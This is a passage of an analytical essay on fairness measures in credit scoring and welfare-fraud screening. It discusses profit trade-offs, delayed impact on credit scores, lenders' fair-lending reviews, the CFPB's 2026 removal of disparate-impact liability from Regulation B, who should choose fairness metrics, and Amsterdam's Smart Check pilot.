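Ignoring race cost the lender almost nothing, while demographic parity cost it 30% of its profit. These figures predate the 2008 financial crisis. The ranking of the rules by profit can also change with the population. If a repaid loan in the 200-person example earns the lender 1 unit and a default loses it 2, equal opportunity yields 73% of the calibrated rule's profit, demographic parity 57% and equalised odds 44%.

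Hardt and colleagues argued that equal opportunity shifts the burden of poor prediction from applicants to the lender, giving the lender a reason to predict better. But *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) cites a 2022 result by Fu and colleagues that parity requirements can make everyone worse off, including the protected group, because firms invest less in accuracy.

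The example shows both effects. The new records on B are worth 4 units to an unconstrained lender but about 10 to a lender bound by equal opportunity, which can then lend more in A as well. Equally good records on ten people in A are also worth 4 units to the unconstrained lender but nothing to the constrained one, because B's approval rate still limits lending in A. Under equal opportunity, a lender therefore gains from better predictions about the group with the higher false negative rate and may gain nothing from better predictions about anyone else.

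### What a loan does to later credit scores

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models how lending rules affect borrowers' credit scores. A borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after a default, so a group's average score depends on who gets loans. A lender that only maximises profit won't lower that average if its loss from a default, relative to its gain from a repayment, is at least as large as the fall in a borrower's score after a default, relative to the rise after a repayment. Such a lender refuses the loans that would lower the average, but it may have to make them to satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity.

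Liu and colleagues simulated this with the same credit data. They assumed that repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default removes 150, so a loan raises the score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity led to so much lending to black borrowers that their average score fell. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the rules led to enough lending to lower their average score.

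With the same 75 and 150 points, the calibrated rule raises the average score in B by 6 points, or by 9 with the new records. The equalised-odds rule lowers it by 0.8 points.

The danger to B is greater when B is a minority. If A and B are the same size and the lender must approve equal shares, the most profitable way to comply is to cut A's loans from 50 to 20 and leave B's unchanged. But if A has ten times as many people, with the same mix of scores, each percentage point of lending adds ten profitable loans in A for every unprofitable one in B. The lender then approves half of each group. B gets 50 loans, 28 of them end in default, and its average score falls by about 25 points. Equal opportunity is even worse for B, with 68 loans and 42 defaults.

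These results depend on how much a default harms the borrower. If a default removed fewer than 19 points instead of 150, even lending to people with a 20% chance of repaying would raise B's average score. Liu and colleagues chose their point values for illustration, and a credit score doesn't measure the benefit of what the loan paid for. Someone who buys a car to get to work and later defaults may still be better off.

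Later research has added interest rates, changing demand for loans and the position of refused applicants. Fang and colleagues study refused applicants, measuring effort as the smallest feasible change, such as a higher income or a lower debt, that would turn a refusal into an approval. An applicant who needs $400 more income faces more effort than a similar applicant who needs $200 more. In mortgage data, rejected women needed more effort on average than rejected men, even when the model met the standard parity tests. Training the model to reduce this gap more than halved it, with modest changes in predictions. A version that also modelled how one change affects others, such as income affecting the debt ratio, cut the gap by over 90% but increased the lender's losses.

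Average effort is a useful warning, but like an error rate, it can mislead because it depends on who remains in the rejected group. When the lender uses the new records, it approves ten more people in B but gives the other 70 lower scores. If effort grows with distance from the cut-off, the gap in average effort between rejected people in A and B widens, even though more good borrowers in B now get loans.

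### How lenders choose among models

*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) describes lenders' practices based on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. The sample left out small lenders and state regulators, and the interviews took place before this year's change in the federal rules.

All the interviewees at regulated lenders described a team responsible for fair lending. The team first checks a model's inputs for protected traits and close stand-ins. If the model approves or prices loans, the team usually also compares its results between groups. Lenders rarely know applicants' race except on mortgages, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses.

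They use several measures for the comparison, which give these results in the example:

| Measure | Original score | With new records on B |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio (B's approval rate divided by A's) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Marginal effect (difference in approval rates) | 30 points | 20 points |
| Standardised mean difference (gap in average scores, in standard deviations) | 0.63 | 0.56 |

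The last measure barely moves because the new records separate good borrowers in B from bad ones without changing B's average score. A team that watched only this measure would see little benefit in collecting the records.

None of these measures uses repayment, so the comparison starts from demographic parity, much as in hiring. One lender in the study instead compared the model's predicted default rate for each group with the group's past default rate, and treated the model as low-risk if it did not worsen the disparity. This is close to base-rate tracking and has the same weakness, because the lender that stopped using rent payments would pass this test.

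If the gap is large, the lender next searches for a less discriminatory algorithm, one that performs about as well with a smaller gap. Most interviewees described drop-one analysis, in which the lender removes one input at a time and retrains the model. A few lenders build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the best. Drop-one analysis only removes information, so a lender using it could never discover that rent payments identify more good borrowers in B.

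The business side decides how much model performance to give up for fairness, and some firms accept no loss at all. Interviewees complained that these same firms let a model's performance fall by several per cent over time before they retrain it. Many firms also keep data on race away from the people who build the models, for fear of disparate treatment. One engineer said modellers had to change a model without being allowed to see what was wrong with it.

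Lenders did this work mainly because regulators examined them. They worried less about private lawsuits than about those examinations. One participant said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review." The programmes are therefore vulnerable when regulators change their position, as they have in 2026.

### The 2026 credit rule

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in every kind of lending, from mortgages to credit cards and business loans. Regulation B, which implements the Act, had recognised disparate impact since 1977 under the name "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes the regulation, removed that test on 22 April 2026, a year after Executive Order 14281. The change has been in force since 21 July.

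*Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (CFPB, 2026) rejects disparate-impact liability mainly because of the Act's wording. The Supreme Court has found such liability in laws with phrases about consequences, such as "otherwise adversely affect" in employment law and "otherwise make unavailable" in the Fair Housing Act. The credit law only forbids a lender to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits. The CFPB also fears that lenders will consider race to avoid lawsuits, which could raise constitutional problems. It fears, too, that they will avoid new methods whose effects they can't predict.

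Opponents point out that Congress had *Griggs* in mind. A 1976 Senate report said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices and should use that case as a guide. The CFPB replies that a report cannot make up for language missing from the statute.

The CFPB has a harder time explaining a section of the Fair Housing Act that bans discrimination in home loans. That section also has no phrase about consequences, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB answers that an exemption there for property appraisers would be pointless if the section did not cover disparate impact, and that the credit law has nothing similar. But the CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress added the exemption well after writing the ban. Two appeals courts found disparate-impact liability in the credit law with little analysis, and two others only assumed it. The Supreme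 Court has not decided whether the credit law allows such liability, and judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

The two sides also disagree about whether helping one group means hurting another. Some opponents told the CFPB that applicants do not compete for a fixed number of loans, as they do for university places. In the example, the new records on B can help one group without hurting another, but the equalised-odds rule cannot, so the fear of racial balancing applies mainly to that rule.

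GAO, Congress's auditing agency, notes that the CFPB expects lower compliance costs and less legal exposure for lenders but lacks the data to estimate the size of either reduction.

### Special purpose credit programmes

The credit law lets lenders run special purpose credit programmes, which can favour a disadvantaged group without counting as discrimination. Before the new rule, a bank could offer easier terms to people who would not qualify under its normal standards, and it could limit the offer to one race or sex if it had a written plan. A for-profit lender can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. It may still use age, religion or marital status, but according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, it needs evidence that each participant would otherwise be refused credit because of that trait. In June, the CFPB withdrew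 its earlier guidance on the programmes (PYMNTS, *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers*, 2026).

The CFPB argues that lenders already may not refuse anyone because of race, so a programme based on race goes further than it needs to. This argument covers only refusals deliberately based on race. A lender refuses the low scorers in B because of their scores, which may reflect earlier exclusion. One commenter put median wealth at about $300,000 for white families and at $45,000 for black families, and blamed the gap on housing policies going back to the 1930s.

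Congress also created the exemption in the same 1976 law that banned racial discrimination in credit, so it evidently thought the ban alone would not be enough. The CFPB replies that other laws, including those on mortgage data and on lending in poorer neighbourhoods, have since changed the market. Those changes are a reason to review the programmes, but large gaps in wealth and home ownership remain.

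Programmes based on income or neighbourhood are still lawful if they are open to people of every race who meet the criteria, and the criteria are not a disguise for race. The new limits also don't apply to non-profit lenders.

### Lawsuits and state laws

The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in federal court in Washington in May 2026, arguing that the rule contradicts the statute and that the CFPB did not properly consider the comments it received. The suit did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case was pending. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in federal court in Boston on 29 October.

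Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages and other home loans under the Fair Housing Act, although the housing department proposed in January to repeal its own regulation on such claims. For car loans and credit cards, they have to rely on state law or persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs in the second suit, surveys the options in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. It lists California, which has seven credit discrimination statutes, among the states with strong protections. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that disparate impact may still break state law, and Maryland added a ban on discriminatory effects to its housing law in May.

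New Jersey has gone furthest towards a full rule. Its regulation of December 2025 covers lending, housing and employment, and on 3 September the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it. The association objects that a challenger can use census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants and need not show that the gap is large (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). In home lending, the lender must also prove that no less discriminatory method would work. The association says the safest response is to make decisions by race, which federal law forbids.

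Census figures can show that a bank has discouraged people in B from applying, which its approval rates would not reveal. This has mattered more since July, because the federal ban on discouraging applicants now covers only statements and images, not decisions such as where to open branches. But a lender judged against census figures may have to answer for differences it did not cause, such as how many people in each group want a loan.

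### Which disparities the law allows

Suppose that A and B are racial groups. The two readings of the law then have these consequences for the example:

| Lending policy | Total in the accounting identity | Credit law as the CFPB reads it | Disparate-impact law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score, one cut-off | 0.0298, all imbalance | Allowed | Allowed if it meets a business need that no less discriminatory method meets as well |
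| Rent payments left out, so nobody in B gets a loan | 0.0351, all imbalance | Allowed unless the aim was to exclude B | Probably unlawful if using them would serve the lender as well |
| Equalised odds by treating the races differently | 0.0365, all miscalibration | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| New records on B, one cut-off | 0.0259, all imbalance | Allowed | Allowed, and possibly required |

Neither reading lets the lender replace imbalance with miscalibration by treating people with the same score differently because of their race. The readings differ over whether the lender has to look for a better score. Under the CFPB's reading, a lender that never considered using rent payments hasn't broken federal credit law, no matter how many good borrowers it refuses. Under disparate-impact law, the lender may have to explain why it didn't use rent payments.

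### The case for each measure in lending

The best argument for calibration within groups is that it protects borrowers as well as lenders. With one cut-off and a calibrated score, the lender doesn't give loans to people in group B at a risk of default that it would consider too high in group A. Calibration is also the easiest measure to reconcile with the law. But a lender can keep its score calibrated while refusing everyone in group B, and it can observe repayment only among people it lends to. Calibration is therefore a reasonable minimum for a lender that has also searched seriously for better data.

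Equal false negative rates address the most serious complaint in lending, which comes from people who would have repaid but are refused the loan they need to buy a home or start a business. The case for equal false positive rates is much weaker. In the example, the equalised-odds rule achieves them by raising the share of B's likely defaulters who get loans from 5.9% to 13.5%, and it is hard to see why anyone in B would be entitled to that. Equal opportunity is therefore a better aim here than equalised odds, so long as the lender pursues it by getting better information, not by lending to people who will probably default.

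The case for demographic parity is strongest when credit records omit evidence that people in one group repay, or when defaulting does the borrower little harm. Default might do little harm on a small loan with no late fees and no report to the credit bureaus, but not on a mortgage. For most other loans, a gap in approval rates is a good reason to look for a better model, but closing the gap by lending to people with low scores would harm many of those it was meant to help.

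## Deciding who may choose

At many lenders, the business side decides how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap between groups, and applicants never learn that anyone made this decision. If choosing a fairness metric is partly a moral decision, building or owning the software doesn't by itself give anyone the right to choose.

### Who has a claim to decide

Developers can see what they give up by choosing each fairness measure and which combinations no score can deliver. But they can't work out from this how bad a needless month in jail is compared with a robbery. In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, Wong criticises what he calls the technical view, in which developers take some idea of fairness as given and look for the best way to implement it. That would work if everyone agreed on the idea, but the two sides of the COMPAS dispute did not.

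The organisation that uses the score knows what happens to flagged people, can move the cut-off and has to answer for the results. It also has its own interests, such as a lender's profit. In public bodies, the decision may never reach a politician. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) cites research on Dutch municipalities where civil servants developed such systems on their own authority.

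Legislators answer to voters and can bind every company at once, so a lender that accepts lower profits for the sake of fairness doesn't lose business to one that refuses. Wong doubts that legislation is enough, because it changes slowly and software can disadvantage groups that no discrimination law covers. Legal protection can also shrink when the government changes, as the US retreat from disparate impact shows.

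Judges hear from the people a decision has hurt and can make the other side explain itself, even when most voters don't care. But they act only after someone sues, and a refused applicant rarely sees how the software treated everyone else.

One argument for including the people affected is that each fairness metric exposes different people to the risk of a mistake, and many moral philosophers think it is wrong, other things being equal, to impose a serious risk on people without their consent. Democratic theorists add the all-affected principle, that people whom a decision significantly affects should have a say in it, directly or through representatives.

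### Why a vote is not enough

Wong doesn't want people simply to vote on fairness measures. He adapts a procedure that Norman Daniels and James Sabin designed for healthcare, where insurers and public bodies must refuse some treatments although people reasonably disagree about which. It has four conditions:

- The decision-maker publishes the measure and the reasons for it, and explains in plain language which groups gain and lose.
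- Those reasons are ones that people looking for fair terms of cooperation would accept as relevant.
- People can challenge the choice, and the decision-maker revises it in response to new evidence or arguments.
- A public regulator enforces the other three conditions.

Wong contrasts this with a 2018 project by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, who asked crowdworkers to vote on which features a model could fairly use. The project counted the workers' preferences but didn't require them to answer anyone who disagreed or listen to the people the model would harm.

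Voting can also fail minorities. Suppose that a population of 2,000 has 100 people in group A and the rest in group B, and that anyone flagged is detained. If everyone votes for the rule that is best for their own group, B's rule wins by 19 to 1, whatever it does to A. Wielinga and Buijsman warn that a system can oppress a group even if an elected government ordered the system.

Wong responds by tightening the second condition, following the philosopher Gabriele Badano. The decision-maker should choose the option that is most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable, and may not override their claims by appealing to overall efficiency. This protects minorities, but it is itself a view about fairness, close to maximin, that a utilitarian would reject. It also leaves open who is worst affected. In a pretrial case, that could be a defendant the court jails needlessly or someone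 a released defendant attacks.

Himmelreich (2023), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes wider participation partly because it overlaps with existing government and uses resources in ways that lead to injustice. People with the most at stake often have the least time and money for meetings. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and finding other ways to represent people who can't take part. They think participation is worth the effort even if it doesn't improve the scores, because officials who shape people's lives without answering to them dominate those people, however good the results.

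### What people choose when asked

In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026; first released in 2025) asked 30 people without AI expertise to make choices about fairness that developers usually make. Each participant spent nearly two hours with a researcher. A program showed them a simple credit model and its decisions on 200 applicants from an old German dataset. They chose which of the applicants' 20 features, such as sex, age or having a telephone, mattered for fairness. For each feature they chose, they picked one of eight fairness measures or made up their own, and said how large a departure from perfect fairness they would accept.

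Four participants cared mainly about whether the model used the right information on ability to repay, so Luo and colleagues left them out of the analysis. The other 26 produced 128 pairings of a feature with a measure:

| Measure | Pairings |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| A measure the participant made up | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Equal approval rates among people alike in some relevant respect | 18 |
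| Similar decisions for similar people | 18 |
| Equalised odds | 10 |
| Equal false positive rates or predictive parity | 3 |
| Demographic parity | 0 |

In this study, counterfactual fairness meant that the model's decision about a person would stay the same if only one feature, such as their sex, changed. Participants who chose it often wanted to stop irrelevant features from influencing the decision. Most participants used different measures for different features. Participants mostly accepted deviations of less than 6%, a stricter limit than the 10% or 20% that developers commonly allow.

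The most popular measure is easy to satisfy. A model that never receives an applicant's sex passes, because changing the applicant's sex can't change its output. The lender that stopped using rent payments would pass too, even though it refused every good borrower in B.

Many of the measures participants invented combined existing ones, and some combinations are very hard to satisfy. Two participants wanted both counterfactual fairness and equal opportunity for sex. Suppose a lender tried this with the 200 people, giving everyone with the same score the same chance of a loan, whatever their group. If high scorers have chance a and low scorers have chance b, good borrowers get loans at a rate of 0.8a + 0.2b in A and 0.5a + 0.5b in B. These rates are equal only if a equals b, which means the lender ignores the score.

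Earlier experiments gave different results. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), Srivastava, Heidari and Krause asked people to compare pairs of algorithms and say which was more discriminatory. Demographic parity matched their answers best for predictions of both crime and skin cancer, although nobody chose it in the credit study. The setting and the list of options may both affect which measure people prefer. Luo and colleagues mention a study of child-maltreatment predictions in which participants had only three measures to choose from and tended to prefer the same one for every feature.

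People also care about having some control. Wielinga and Buijsman describe a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods. People thought the algorithm was fairer when they could discuss and change the result, but explaining how it worked had no such effect. Even so, 80% of the groups changed nothing. They may have valued being heard, or they may have found that they couldn't improve on the division.

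The credit study is small, and a participant who chose many features counts many times in the table. Even a much larger survey couldn't show that a popular measure was right. If a prejudice is widespread, the most popular measure may reflect it, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. Surveys are better at revealing concerns that developers have missed. For example, 15 of the 26 participants wanted to check whether the model treated people with and without a telephone fairly.

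### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam consulted widely before using its own model. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications and sent those above 0.56 to investigators, who could demand bank statements and visit applicants at home. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 features, which did not include sex, nationality or age. The city shared the model with journalists and ran their tests on its data. The results are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

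City officials chose the definition of fairness. They wanted the model to wrongly flag the same share of each group, counting all its applicants, so that every group would carry an equal burden of needless investigations. They decided against the false discovery rate because they thought it was too narrowly about efficiency. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
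|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city's measure depends on the base rate and has a different denominator from the false positive rate, although press accounts sometimes call it by that name. The figures imply that 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in these data needed investigation. Even if the city had reduced the non-Dutch share to 13.7%, non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants who needed none. Those non-Dutch applicants could reasonably deny that the burden was equal.

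The first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city responded by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western applicants, and it did the reverse among the other cases. This raised the base rate for Western applicants in the training data and lowered it for non-Western applicants, so the model learned less of the difference between the two groups.

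After the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The city hadn't checked the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which also grew substantially.

The city had also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected to treating age as a sign of fraud, to the amount of personal data involved and to the lack of democratic control. The city removed age and some other features, but in March 2022 the council still advised it to stop, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

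Officials continued anyway, and the elected city council learned about the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. This weakens Himmelreich's objection that participation duplicates existing government, because here the existing government hardly took part. But an early vote in the city council might have solved that problem without creating a new body.

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications in 2023. According to the journalists, the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city, however, reported that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, that false positives fell and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

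The two accounts contradict each other on performance. Lighthouse Reports plausibly attributes the extra flags to a cut-off that was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

Both accounts could be right about bias, because the pilot was small. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six, even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women.

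In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project because the city couldn't be sure that the model didn't discriminate. The project's manager had wanted another year of testing. The following April, the city council agreed to end the project. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy.

When the city ended the project, caseworkers took charge of the screening again. In the city's own tests, they had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, so the city still had a disparity to justify. The city promised a report on bias among caseworkers, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

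### What European law leaves to judges

European equality law would not have determined which measure Amsterdam should use. Under it, a neutral practice is indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that judges decide case by case which groups to compare, what evidence to accept and how large a disparity is too large. The EU's Court of Justice has set no general threshold comparable to the American four-fifths rule. A developer therefore can't program the legal standard into a model, because judges settle part of it only when they consider a case.

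Wachter and colleagues still want courts to have consistent statistics, so they propose comparing a group's share of those refused with its share of those accepted, overall and among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. In the 200-person example, group B makes up 62% of those refused a loan and 29% of those approved. The disparity disappears among people with the same score, as the gap in Berkeley's admissions did within departments. A judge would still have to decide whether the score is a legitimate basis for comparison.

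This lets judges consider how much harm a practice does, but institutions can't be sure in advance what the law allows.

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone sues. The systems it classes as high-risk include those that assess eligibility for public benefits, creditworthiness, job applicants and the risk of reoffending. Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. They may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Public bodies and some private users, including lenders that score credit applicants, must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The Act doesn't require any particular fairness measure or set a maximum gap between groups.

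Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed here. Institutions should therefore check the date in the Act's current consolidated text.

### A written justification

Whoever chooses should record the reasons. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, argues that decision-makers owe justifications to the people they make decisions about. The argument is based on public reason, the democratic ideal of justifying decisions by principles that people with different moral views can accept. Buijsman adds that a trade-off is hard to defend without such reasons, so the public may not accept it.

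Amsterdam published a description of Smart Check, now in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry. The city lists the data and safeguards and states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. But the entry doesn't include the measure behind that statement or the alternatives the city rejected. The statement remained after a September 2025 update, although the pilot had cast doubt on it two years earlier.

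A more useful record would have five parts. For Smart Check, it could have looked like this:

| Part | What the city could have written |
|---|---|
| Harms | A needless investigation can delay payments and lead to home visits. A missed error can leave someone with a debt to the city. |
| Claim | Every applicant has an equal claim to be spared a needless investigation. (If only people whose applications need no investigation have this claim, the city should compare false positive rates instead.) |
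| Evidence on base rates | The rates in our data are 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. They rest partly on subjective judgments by staff, so we will investigate a random sample of applications to check the gap. |
| Rejected alternatives | Equal false discovery rates, equal false positive rates, keeping the caseworkers' screening, and the Participation Council's advice to stop, with a reason for rejecting each. |
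| Result that would reopen the choice | A gap of more than three percentage points in the share wrongly flagged, between any two groups of at least 2,500 applicants, or more investigations than under the old process. |

The city should set the figures in the last row before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to explain away a bad one. If the model wrongly flags about a tenth of applicants, a three-point gap between groups of that size would almost never arise by chance. The groups should include some that nobody tried to correct for, such as parents. The record should also name someone outside the project who can stop the project if the limit is exceeded, a power the Participation Council did not have.
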